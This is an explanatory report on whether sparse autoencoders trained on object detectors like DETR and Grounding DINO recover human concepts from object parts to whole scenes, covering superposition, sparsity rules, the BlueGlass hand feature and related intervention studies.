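# Whether sparse autoencoders find human concepts in object detectors, from object parts to whole scenes

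## Object detectors, sparse autoencoders and levels of concept

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a score and either a class label or a matching phrase. To get from the pixels to the boxes, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Its designers choose how it learns but don't specify what the activations represent.

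A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that represents such activations using a few features from a large set. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, then applied it to image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which turn a picture into vectors without drawing boxes around objects. Many of the resulting features seem to match things people have words for. If the same holds for detectors, an SAE trained on one should contain a feature for hands, one for people, and perhaps one for living things in general or for people playing outdoors. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "a feature for hands" means.

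### One photograph through a detector

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) built DETR, a transformer detector whose design is the basis for Grounding DINO and many others. DETR processes a photograph of a person in a park, holding a phone in one hand and throwing a ball for a dog with the other, as follows.

A convolutional network, called the backbone, shrinks the image by a factor of 32 on each side, so a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high becomes a 20-by-15 grid of 300 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Another layer reduces the 2,048 numbers to 256. The encoder then passes the 300 vectors through six layers of self-attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mix of all the others, so the vector at the dog's ear also contains information about the grass and the ball. Attention maps from the trained model suggest that the encoder already separates individual objects from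 one another.

The decoder works on a different set of vectors, the object queries. DETR has 100 of them, and their starting values are the same for every image. In each of the six decoder layers, the queries exchange information with one another, take in more from the 300 image positions and pass through a small feed-forward network. By the end, one query describes the dog, another the person and another the phone. A final small network turns each query into four numbers for the box (two for its centre, one each for height and width) and a probability for each class, one of which is "no object".

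During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one query and pushes all unpaired queries towards "no object". COCO, the set of everyday photographs that Carion and colleagues used, has about seven labelled objects per image, so most of the 100 queries end up describing no object. Each slot tends towards certain areas of the image and certain box sizes, but it isn't reserved for one class of object. DETR found all 24 giraffes in an artificial picture, although no training image had more than 13. What a slot describes changes from photograph to photograph, so finding out what the network has computed about the dog means reading the vector in the slot.

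*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector of the same name that replaces the fixed list of classes with text. It extends a detector called DINO, which is unrelated to the image encoder DINOv2 despite the similar name. The user supplies a photograph and some words, such as "person, phone, dog". A language model turns the words into vectors of 256 numbers, the same length as the image vectors, and six layers of attention mix the two sets. The detector then computes the similarity between every image vector (typically more than 10,000) and every word vector. It turns the 900 image positions that best match any word into queries.

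Each query has a position part, which holds a provisional box taken from the image, and a content part. *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024), which describes an open re-implementation, reports that the content part starts as all zeros and that training adjusts this starting value. The decoder layers add everything the content part holds about a particular image, such as the dog and the park in it. These layers follow DETR's pattern but add a step in which the queries take in information from the words. To label a box, the model multiplies its finished query with each word vector to get a score for each word, and a high score for "dog" means the box is labeled as a dog.

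Because of this design, changing the prompt changes the decoder's queries and activations, even when the photograph stays the same. A feature that fires on the dog's query may therefore reflect the dog, the word "dog" in the prompt, or the match between the two.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to look for a hand concept is to check each of the 256 numbers in a query for one that rises when there is a hand. This partly works in some networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared single units of image classifiers with labelled concepts and found many good matches. They then randomly rotated the 256-unit activation space of one layer, which preserves all the information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The individual units in that layer therefore matched more concepts than random directions did.

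Two problems undermine the approach for a detector's queries. The first is that a query is a vector passed from layer to layer, and the axes of such a vector have no special status. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), explains that axes matter where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, as inside a feed-forward block. The network applies no such function to the vector passed between layers, so a concept may lie along any direction in it.

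The other is that units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

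The pentagon fits five properties into two dimensions, but their readouts interfere. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one property is present at strength 1, a readout along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. A later step can filter out small false readings like that. But if two properties are present at strength 1 with an absent one between them on the pentagon, the absent one reads 0.62, while the two present ones partly cancel and read only 0.19 each. The scheme therefore works only if properties seldom occur together. Larger spaces have more room. A space of 256 dimensions has at most 256 directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the dimension.

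Superposition remains a hypothesis for real networks. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units do not prove it, since Lecomte and others have produced such units in networks that had at least as many neurons as properties to represent. Barez and colleagues add that methods like the SAE can find readable features even where there is no superposition. The case for trying an SAE on a detector therefore doesn't depend on the theory, and a successful SAE wouldn't confirm it.

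### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE takes one activation vector, computes a much longer vector from it, keeps only a few entries of the longer vector, and tries to rebuild the original from those. The design assumes that a large collection of images involves many concepts, but any single image or box involves only a few.

In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, the TopK SAE, there are three formulas. For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ features:

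$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and the product gives each feature a raw reading. TopK keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero, a step that Makhzani and Frey set out in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has one column per feature, the feature's direction, and it adds up the directions of the surviving features in proportion to their activations. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. Training changes the weights so as to shrink $L$, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. (Older SAEs have no fixed $k$ and instead add a penalty on the total activation.)

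In a toy example, the activation is $x = (3, 4, 5, -3)$, and the autoencoder has six features, $k = 2$ and no offset. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, which is how Gao and colleagues start training. Each raw reading is then the dot product of $x$ and the feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Raw reading | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
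| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | 0 |

Features 1 and 4 remain active. The decoder computes 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 5.8 × (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4, 4.64, −3.48). This differs from $x$ by 0.36 in the third coordinate and 0.48 in the fourth, so $L$ = 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36. For comparison, the squared length of $x$ is 59.

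Features 5 and 6 have high raw readings only because their directions overlap with those of features 1 and 4. This is the same interference as in the pentagon, and TopK removes it here. With $k = 3$, TopK would keep feature 5, and the loss would rise from 0.36 to about 16.8. Training would then change the weights, so what a feature ends up meaning depends partly on settings such as $k$ that are unrelated to the photograph.

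In a real detector, $x$ might be a query of 256 numbers, and a dictionary sixteen times as wide would have 4,096 features.

The three formulas contain no term for human concepts such as hands or dogs. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and we can reasonably hope, but not assume, that the features that do this best are also ones people would name. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features and $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but its features would have no interesting structure. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue that for image models in general, a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and sparse activations are at most necessary for features to match human concepts, and do not guarantee it.

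In this report, a feature is one hidden unit of an SAE with its direction; papers also call it a latent, a unit or an atom. A concept is a category that people recognise and can name or label. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more widely, for any reusable piece of information in a network, whether or not people have a word for it. Their wider use matters when interpreting negative results, because a feature that matches no human label may still have a definite function in the detector.

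### Levels of concept

The photograph of the park contains concepts of quite different sizes.

| Level | In the photograph | What someone labelling it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Object part | hand | a region inside the person's box |
| Object | person, dog, phone | one box |
| Broad category | living thing | one box, but the person and the dog both count |
| Activity | playing outdoors | several objects, how they relate, and the setting |
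| Scene | park | the whole image |

A detector's labels mostly name whole objects. COCO's 80 object classes include person, dog and cell phone, but not hand or park. A feature for a concept at another level, such as a hand or a park, would therefore be something the detector learned without a label. This is less certain for Grounding DINO, because most versions also train on phrases or captions, and a caption can mention a park.

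Labels for testing features exist at several levels of concept. Bau and colleagues merged five datasets into one with 584 objects, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. One pixel can carry several of these labels. For example, a black pixel on the front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A feature that fires there could represent any of the three, and we need other images to tell which. The merged dataset has no separate level for broad categories or activities, where labels are most needed to test claims about abstract concepts in a detector.

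Writers on neural networks use "hierarchy" for at least three relations with different properties, so calling the table a hierarchy is not specific enough.

The part-whole relation holds between a hand and a person. The hand's region lies inside the person's region, but either can be visible without the other, since a picture may be cropped at the wrist or the person may have both hands in their pockets. The is-a relation holds between a dog and an animal, or a person and a living thing. Every box around a dog is also a box around an animal, so a feature for animals should fire on every input that sets off a feature for dogs. Testing for is-a means comparing which inputs two features fire on, while testing for part-whole means comparing regions within a single image. A pair of features could pass one of these tests and fail the other. The relation between a person and a park fits neither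 pattern, because the person is in the park but is neither a part of it nor a kind of park.

Depth in the network, meaning the layer at which information becomes readable, is a separate kind of level. Fair evidence suggests that image networks process simple features before complex ones. In vision transformers, *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found colours and textures in early layers and objects in late ones. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used linear probes, which are linear readouts trained with labels on each layer's activations. It found that the boundaries between things were easiest to read at layer 5, and the distance of surfaces from the camera at layer 8. These findings don't show whether a network treats a dog as an animal or a hand as part of a person. In the older convolutional networks that Bau and colleagues examined, colours and textures dominated the first layers, but objects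 and parts both became common in the last layer, so parts did not appear before wholes.

The inference from a layer's depth to its level of concept is weaker still in a detector's decoder. Carion and colleagues trained every decoder layer to output complete boxes with classes. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors on a scale of 0 to 100, rises by 8.2 points between the first layer and the last. Later layers give a better version of the same kind of answer, so there is no reason to expect parts at layer 1 and scenes at layer 6. *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) describes "hierarchical feature learning" in Grounding DINO, but its evidence is a change across decoder layers in how readable classes and boxes are, which doesn't establish is-a or part-whole relations.

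### What it means to recover a concept

Papers on SAEs often report that the features "recover" human concepts. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) consider a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This standard combines several conditions, and a feature can meet some without meeting the others.

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes around people, 400 of which show a hand. A feature fires on 50 boxes, all of which show a hand. Anyone who looks through those 50 will call it the hand feature. It never fires on a box without a hand, but it also doesn't fire on 350 of the 400 boxes with one. Its precision (the share of its firings that are right) is 100%, and its recall (the share of hands it detects) is 12.5%. It may be a feature for raised hands, or for hands holding something. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem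 in language models, where a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well, although it covers many uses of the word on which the feature didn't fire. This mistake is easy to make because people commonly name a feature by looking at its top-activating examples, which contain no information about the cases it misses.

Even perfect precision and recall would not show that a feature responds to the concept itself rather than to something that usually appears with it. Suppose nearly every hand in the test images holds a phone, and nearly every phone is in a hand. A feature for hands, one for phones and one for held phones would all fire on nearly the same boxes. Four kinds of picture would distinguish them: a hand with a phone, an empty hand, a phone on a bench, and neither. A hand feature would fire on the first two, a phone feature on the first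 and third, and a held-phone feature only on the first. Everyday photographs may include too few empty hands and unheld phones to tell these features apart.

A match between a feature and a label is only a correlation, which can come from the background or from something that often appears with the attribute. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) therefore require that, if a feature encodes an attribute, changing only that attribute in the picture should switch the feature on or off accordingly.

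Where a feature fires also doesn't establish which concept it represents. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied SAE features from CLIP and traced each activation back to the parts of the image that produced it. One feature, which they named "Despair", was strongest on a patch of bare floor, but a frowning face and spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. Such displaced features were rare in early layers and made up about 14% of those they checked by hand at layer 22. Detector queries may well raise the same problem, since attention gives each of them access to the whole image, so a feature that fires on the dog's query could be responding to the park.

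Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that turning a feature for hands up or down changes what the model does about hands, since an SAE could detect hands faithfully from activations that the detector never uses. Their test changes the feature and then observes the output, so it runs in the opposite direction from the intervention that Klotz and colleagues propose.

All of these claims get harder to test as the concepts become higher-level. You can remove a hand from a photograph and change little else, but removing "playing outdoors" requires taking away the ball, stopping the dog or moving everyone inside, and each of those edits changes several concepts at once.

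## What has been found inside an object detector

The direct evidence comes from what appears to be the only SAE study of a box detector so far. It is one of three case studies that Nandigramwar and colleagues at Intel Labs used to demonstrate BlueGlass, a software package for examining AI models that they published in July 2025. They trained an SAE on Grounding DINO and looked for features that a person could name. Their description of the study is little more than a page long.

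### Named features in Grounding DINO

The team recorded the vectors, one per query, that Grounding DINO's decoder passes from layer to layer. They normalised these vectors and trained a TopK SAE on them. For each feature, they collected the 64 boxes in COCO's validation images on which it fired most strongly, and a person looked for what those boxes had in common.

The published examples all come from decoder layer 4 and fall into four groups. Some features fired on animals and others on parts of objects. A third group, which Nandigramwar and colleagues call abstractions, includes features related to people playing on a ground. The fourth includes a feature for hands, which they treat separately because they suspect it causes the detector to make mistakes.

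Taken at face value, these examples cover parts, broad categories and activities. Nandigramwar and colleagues add that the detector's training data contained no labels for the parts or the abstractions. But most versions of Grounding DINO were trained on phrases and captions that may well mention hands and games, and someone would have to search that text to find out.

The prompt may also have shaped the features, but Nandigramwar and colleagues don't state which words they used. The labels they mention, knife and cell phone, are COCO classes, so they probably prompted with COCO's class list. If so, the animal features could partly reflect animal names in the prompt, but the hand feature can't come from the word "hand", which isn't on that list.

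The examples show that at least a few features have top boxes with an obvious common theme. Nandigramwar and colleagues don't report what share of the dictionary they could name, so we don't know how typical these features are. They also don't report $k$ or the dictionary size, and twenty good features out of 200 would be a very different result from twenty out of 4,000. They leave out the reconstruction error too, so the SAE may have missed much of what the queries contain.

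They also don't say how many people named the features or whether two people would have chosen the same names. They give no precision or recall at any concept level, so nobody can tell whether the part features are better or worse than the animal ones. There is no baseline showing how many nameable groups of boxes an SAE with random weights would produce. The 64 top boxes are also a tiny sample of a feature's behaviour. The usual COCO validation set has 5,000 images with 900 queries each, which makes 4.5 million vectors per layer, or about 70,000 for each top box.

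BlueGlass reports no interventions either, although its software includes a "patcher" for changing activations while a model runs. The software also supports Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested design might suit a search for general and specific features, but the published examples come from a TopK SAE. That SAE was a demonstration of the software, and the examples are best read as candidates for testing. These gaps are not evidence against the features.

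### Classes and boxes, layer by layer

A separate case study in the same paper is less relevant to levels of concept than it looks. Nandigramwar and colleagues trained two linear probes on each decoder layer of Grounding DINO, one to predict each object's class and the other its box. They trained the probes to reproduce the detector's own outputs, then measured average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. For comparison, they did the same with DINO, the detector that Grounding DINO extends.

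In both detectors, the probes did moderately well in the early layers, worse in the middle and best at the end. For classes, the dip appeared only with label sets that had many classes. Nandigramwar and colleagues call the three stages extraction, reorganisation and refinement. They argue that the dip marks a shift from generic features to abstract ones that the detector builds from simpler parts, which they call "hierarchical feature learning".

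The rise at the end is expected because, with a fixed prompt, Grounding DINO's label scores are a linear function of the final query. A linear probe on the last layer should therefore come close to the detector's own predictions.

The dip is more interesting, but their theory of it has a gap. They describe it as a fall and rise in $I(Z_\ell;Y)$, the mutual information between the activations $Z_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and the correct answer $Y$. When each layer computes only from the one before it, however,

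$$I(Z_{\ell+1};Y) \le I(Z_\ell;Y),$$

so information that a layer has lost can't come back later. Decoder layers can regain some, because they keep taking in more from the image. But the probes measure something narrower than mutual information, namely how much a linear readout can extract. Accuracy could dip simply because the middle layers hold the same information in a form that is harder to read linearly.

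The position part of a query already holds a provisional box, so a decoder layer only has to correct it. A probe that must predict the whole box from the content part may therefore do badly in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

Nandigramwar and colleagues also cite the random hierarchy model, a theory of learning in which coarse labels depend on finer features arranged in a tree. That model assumes hierarchical data, so citing it doesn't show that a detector has learned a hierarchy. They also argue that a purely linear network could not compress or compose its inputs, but this shows at most that nonlinear steps make a dip possible.

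The probes didn't use SAE features, so the dip, whatever its cause, concerns the detector's layers. It can't show whether the SAE has a general animal feature above a dog feature.

### Hands, phones, dogs and frisbees

Nandigramwar and colleagues report that their SAE's hand feature often fired on boxes that the detector had labelled as something people hold, such as a knife or a cell phone, even where that object was absent or hard to make out. They suggest that the detector may sometimes use the hand as a shortcut to infer the object.

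That is plausible, but they observed only that a feature and a label occur together. A query that describes a phone also draws on the pixels around it, so it could carry information about the hand while the label depends on the phone. The closed fingers might also look like a phone to the detector, in which case the mistake is about shape and not context. Removing the hand from the photograph or switching the feature off would help to separate these explanations. They also don't discuss the detector's confidence or give a rate for the mistakes. Confidence matters because all 900 queries have some best-matching label, and a "knife" with a score near zero would never be shown to a user.

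Researchers ran tests of this kind on detectors before anyone applied SAEs to them. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) examines two convolutional detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and two segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The researchers treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a concept, without using an SAE to separate overlapping concepts, and tested which channels a particular detection relied on.

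Dreyer and colleagues' method starts from the score of one detected box and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the score among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 8 and two channels contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. A channel's total is its relevance to that box. Dreyer and colleagues could also see which region a channel had responded to by following only that channel's share back to the pixels. They defined a context score as the fraction of positive relevance that falls outside the object's box.

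In YOLOv6, the researchers found channels that linked the class "person" with kites, horses, beaches and surfboards. Frisbee detections relied on channels for dogs. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score (before its conversion to a probability) by about 6% in pictures that contained a dog, and had no significant effect in pictures without one. This difference makes it unlikely that the score fell merely because the change had damaged the network. However, a 6% contribution is modest, and the lost frisbee is a single example.

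Surfboards gave a similar but asymmetric result. Switching off person channels hurt surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard channels hurt person detections. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Hands and phones should show the same asymmetry if phones in COCO usually appear in someone's hand.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared switching off the channels most relevant to a detection with switching off those that fired most strongly. On their measure of how far the output falls, the best relevance method scored 2.39 in YOLOv5 and 1.45 in YOLOv6, while choosing by peak activation scored 1.46 and 0.83. This suggests that a detection often doesn't depend on a channel that is strongly active. The top 64 boxes for the hand feature were selected by activation, so they are weak evidence that the detector uses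 that feature.

### Reading a scene from single boxes

The features for people playing raise a different problem. *EIVE* (2026), a method for explaining single detections, describes each query in this type of detector as gathering visual evidence for one potential object. "People playing" describes several objects and a setting, so no single query is meant to represent it.

A query can still pick up such information from the other queries and from the rest of the image. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes both routes. But 64 boxes around people at play would look much the same whether the feature stood for a running posture, sports clothes, or a small figure on a green background. Han and colleagues warn that top-activating images explain a feature well only when the feature is tied to a place in the image, and a feature for a scene is not.

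The boxes may also come from only a few photographs. A picture of a football match can contain a dozen players, so six such pictures could supply all 64 boxes. The viewer might then mistake one sport in one kind of stadium for a general concept of play.

Comparing the queries within a picture could help distinguish a scene feature from a posture feature. A scene feature should fire on the ball and the dog as well as the person, while a posture feature should fire only on people, including a person running for a bus. Nandigramwar and colleagues report no such comparison.

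Concepts broader than a single object are easier to find where one vector has to summarise the whole scene. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained SAEs on two driving models, GTRS and iPad, which use camera images and the car's own speed to score a set of possible paths. The models compute one vector per path, much as a detector computes one per box, but each vector has to represent everything relevant to whether the path is safe. Motzkus and Bernhard grouped features that fired on similar inputs and found clusters for intersections and lane markings, for following other traffic, and for driving on straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead, with different features for different distances, types or colours.

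Even here, a feature named "intersection" could reflect one memorized junction, because the driving data contain many frames from the same journeys. To limit this risk, Motzkus and Bernhard kept their dictionary small. With TopK SAEs of 256 features, the best single feature for each of the car's own readings, such as its speed, had an average correlation of 0.85 with that reading. With 1,024 features, the average fell to 0.80 or 0.76, depending on $k$, as the information spread over more features. Motzkus and Bernhard also state that an SAE doesn't guarantee a clear meaning for every feature, and that a complete dictionary of named features is generally not feasible.

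The car-ahead features resemble the hand feature in one respect. They influenced the model's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. Unlike the Grounding DINO study, this one measured features' influence on the output, by replacing a feature's activation with its average and seeing how much each score changed.

### Segmentation and other neighbouring models

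The closest SAE work with interventions on a model that locates things in images is *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026). It trained SAEs on SegFormer, a transformer, and U-Net, a convolutional network, both of which mark tumours in brain scans pixel by pixel. It named features automatically by comparing where each one fired with the true outline of the tumour and with the edge of the brain. It found several features for each type of tissue, which differed in position, size and shape.

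They then tried adjusting the features to change the model's output. A SegFormer trained on adult scans marks too much swelling in children's scans, and its overlap with the true swelling was only 39.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Turning down the swelling features raised the overlap to 74.2 but lowered the score for dead tissue by about two points. For a model trained on children and applied to adults, turning the features up helped much less, raising the overlap from 45.2 to 49.3 at best. In a separate test on the adult model, changing randomly chosen features had little effect, which suggests that the choice of feature matters. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they tried a range of strengths with the correct outlines available, which a hospital would not have.

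This is stronger evidence than the Grounding DINO examples on whether features affect the output, but it provides little evidence about unlabelled concepts. The tissue types were classes in the training data, so the SAE recovered distinctions that the model had learned from labels. In a detector, the equivalent would be a feature for dogs that affects the output, not one for hands or play.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) studied a model that finds the corners of a runway in an approaching aircraft's camera image. They used K-SVD, an older method that, like a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds activations from a few directions, but has no trained encoder. They classed a direction as content if it behaved alike across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as style if it didn't. Almost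 all the weight in the model's final linear step fell on content directions. Their test distinguishes runway structure from haze and colour without anyone naming the directions, but it doesn't sort the content into parts and wholes.

Some papers are less relevant to object detectors than their titles suggest. *SegCompass* (2026) combines an SAE with the image encoder of SAM, a widely used segmentation model, but the SAE is applied to the hidden states of a vision-language model, so the work doesn't show what SAM represents. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) also studies a vision-language model, in this case one that assesses hazards on building sites, but its procedure would carry over to detectors. The researchers ranked SAE features by how well each separated images with and without a worker, an excavator or a given relation between the two, then evaluated the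 selected features on held-out images. Applying this procedure to Grounding DINO's queries, with labels for hands and for people at play, would measure how well the features in the published examples match those concepts.

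## Where to read the detector and how to train the autoencoder

An SAE can find only what its training vectors contain, so the choice of where to record activations favours some levels of concept over others. Grounding DINO has image vectors from the backbone, the same vectors after the encoder has mixed in the prompt, and object queries. It has no single vector for the whole image, so anyone who needs one has to construct it.

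### Patches, queries and whole images

The backbone of the smaller Grounding DINO model produces several grids of vectors, the finest with one vector for every 8 pixels and the coarsest with one for every 32, as Liu and colleagues describe. A hand 40 pixels wide spans five positions in the finest grid and about one in the coarsest. In the finest grid, the hand therefore has separate vectors from the elbow or the face, so this grid is the natural place to look for parts. In vision transformers generally, Han and colleagues say features trained on patch vectors often correspond to an object part, a texture or an element of the scene.

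Grounding DINO doesn't use the text prompt until after the image backbone, so a feature learned from backbone vectors can't depend on the prompt. But the backbone is far from the output, so the detector may never use what the feature represents when it draws a box.

The choice of layer also matters. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found the familiar order in SAEs trained on six layers of CLIP: colours and textures first, then objects, and whole scenes in the latest layers. Its case studies used layer 18 of 24 because the features there matched objects well. These are impressions from examples, and a detector's backbone may differ, but they are a reason to try more than one layer.

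Each encoder vector still corresponds to a position on the grid, but it also contains information from other positions and from the prompt, which makes the cause of an activation harder to identify.

A patch vector may not describe its own patch. Some image encoders develop patches with unusually large activations, which seem to store information about the whole image, and some versions of DINOv2 have extra vectors, called registers, to store this information instead. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), an SAE trained on all of a model's vectors, registers and patches together, explained 81% of the variance. SAEs trained only on the registers or high-activation patches rebuilt them less faithfully, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals. Grounding DINO has a different kind of backbone, so someone who finds a "park" feature firing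 on blank sky should check whether that model has similar patches.

Object queries are a good place to read object concepts, because they compete until each specialises in a different object, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes. Broad categories such as animals should also be readable here, because one box contains the evidence for them. Parts are harder to read from queries. If a person's query contains information about a hand, a feature can show that the hand is present but not where it is. A spare query may also specialise in the hand itself, which could explain the hand boxes that Nandigramwar and colleagues found.

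To recognize a scene or an activity, the model has to gather information from across the image. CLIP has a dedicated vector for this, the class token. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that few SAE features were active on the class token in early layers and many more from about layers 6 and 7, which is consistent with the token gathering information gradually. The division between local and global isn't strict, though. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) sorts CLIP's features by whether they encode local detail or the wider context, which is a separate question from what the features are about.

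The obvious substitute in a detector is an average over the 900 queries. Each query contributes only 1/900 of the average, so a single hand barely affects it, and most of it comes from queries whose boxes contain no labelled object. Averaging only the confident queries would help, but it would still discard relations between objects. A photo of a person throwing a ball to a dog and a photo of the same three things in separate corners could have nearly the same average, unless the individual queries already encode who is doing what. If an SAE found "playing outdoors" in the average, this would show that the information exists across the queries, but not that the detector ever combines it.

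### Five sparsity rules

Every SAE in common use computes a raw reading for each feature, $v = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, where $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is an optional per-feature offset. The types differ in which readings they keep and in what they add to the squared reconstruction error. The table applies four of the rules for keeping readings to the earlier toy example, whose six features had raw readings of 5.0, 0.0, 0.6, 5.8, 4.5 and 3.5.

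| SAE | Activation $z_i$ | Added to the squared error | Features kept in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | $\max(v_i, 0)$ | $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| JumpReLU | $v_i$ if $v_i > \theta_i$, otherwise 0 | $\lambda$ × number of active features | 1, 4, 5 (if every $\theta_i = 4$) |
| TopK | $v_i$ if positive and among the $k$ largest for this input, otherwise 0 | nothing | 1, 4 (if $k = 2$) |
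| BatchTopK | $v_i$ if positive and among the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ inputs, otherwise 0 | nothing | depends on the other inputs |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied an SAE to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, used the L1 penalty. This penalty grows with total activation, which makes features sparse but also makes the surviving activations systematically too small. For a single active feature of unit length with reading $v$, the value that minimises $(v - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $z = v - \lambda/2$, which is too low by $\lambda/2$. JumpReLU avoids this by penalising the number of active features rather than their size. That number changes in jumps, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

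TopK sets the number of active features directly by keeping the $k$ largest readings for every input. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest readings across the whole batch, with an average of $k$ per input. If $k = 2$ and the batch contains the toy example and a second input whose largest reading is 3.0, BatchTopK keeps four readings. These are 5.8, 5.0, 4.5 and 3.5, all from the toy example, so the second input has no active features. Letting the number vary could suit a detector, where a query on a person probably needs more features than one on blank wall. The outcome for an input shouldn't depend on the others in its batch, so after training BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) sets it from a moving average of the thresholds seen in training.

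The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the loss. It puts the features in a fixed order and asks the first few to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $M$ lists the group sizes. In the toy example with TopK and groups of two and six features, features 1 and 2 alone rebuild (3, 4, 0, 0), with an error of 34, while the full set has an error of 0.36. Almost all the loss comes from the small group, so training pushes the early features to cover more of what inputs have in common. The design assumes that a few broad features explain much of each activation and narrower ones refine it. This favours categories like "animal", but doesn't establish that the method recovers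 a true hierarchy.

### What each rule can and cannot find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules also determine which concepts an SAE can find. On this account, a feature can match a concept only if its receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires, has the same shape as the region where the concept's activations lie.

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates from the rest. For example, if birds far away, at middle distance and nearby produce short, medium and long vectors in the same direction, no flat boundary can isolate the medium ones. A TopK feature must also be among the $k$ largest to fire, so it fires in wedges around certain directions and can isolate only concepts that differ in angle. Fixing $k$ also builds in the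 assumption that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions.

The researchers tested the point about boundaries on artificial two-dimensional clusters, scoring features by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK was mediocre on both. To test the point about dimensions, they built five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters varying in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

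Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two restrictions. Each feature fires on inputs near its reference point in activation space, and the number of active features can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best features matched the parts of speech perfectly, while the F1 of ReLU and JumpReLU features peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

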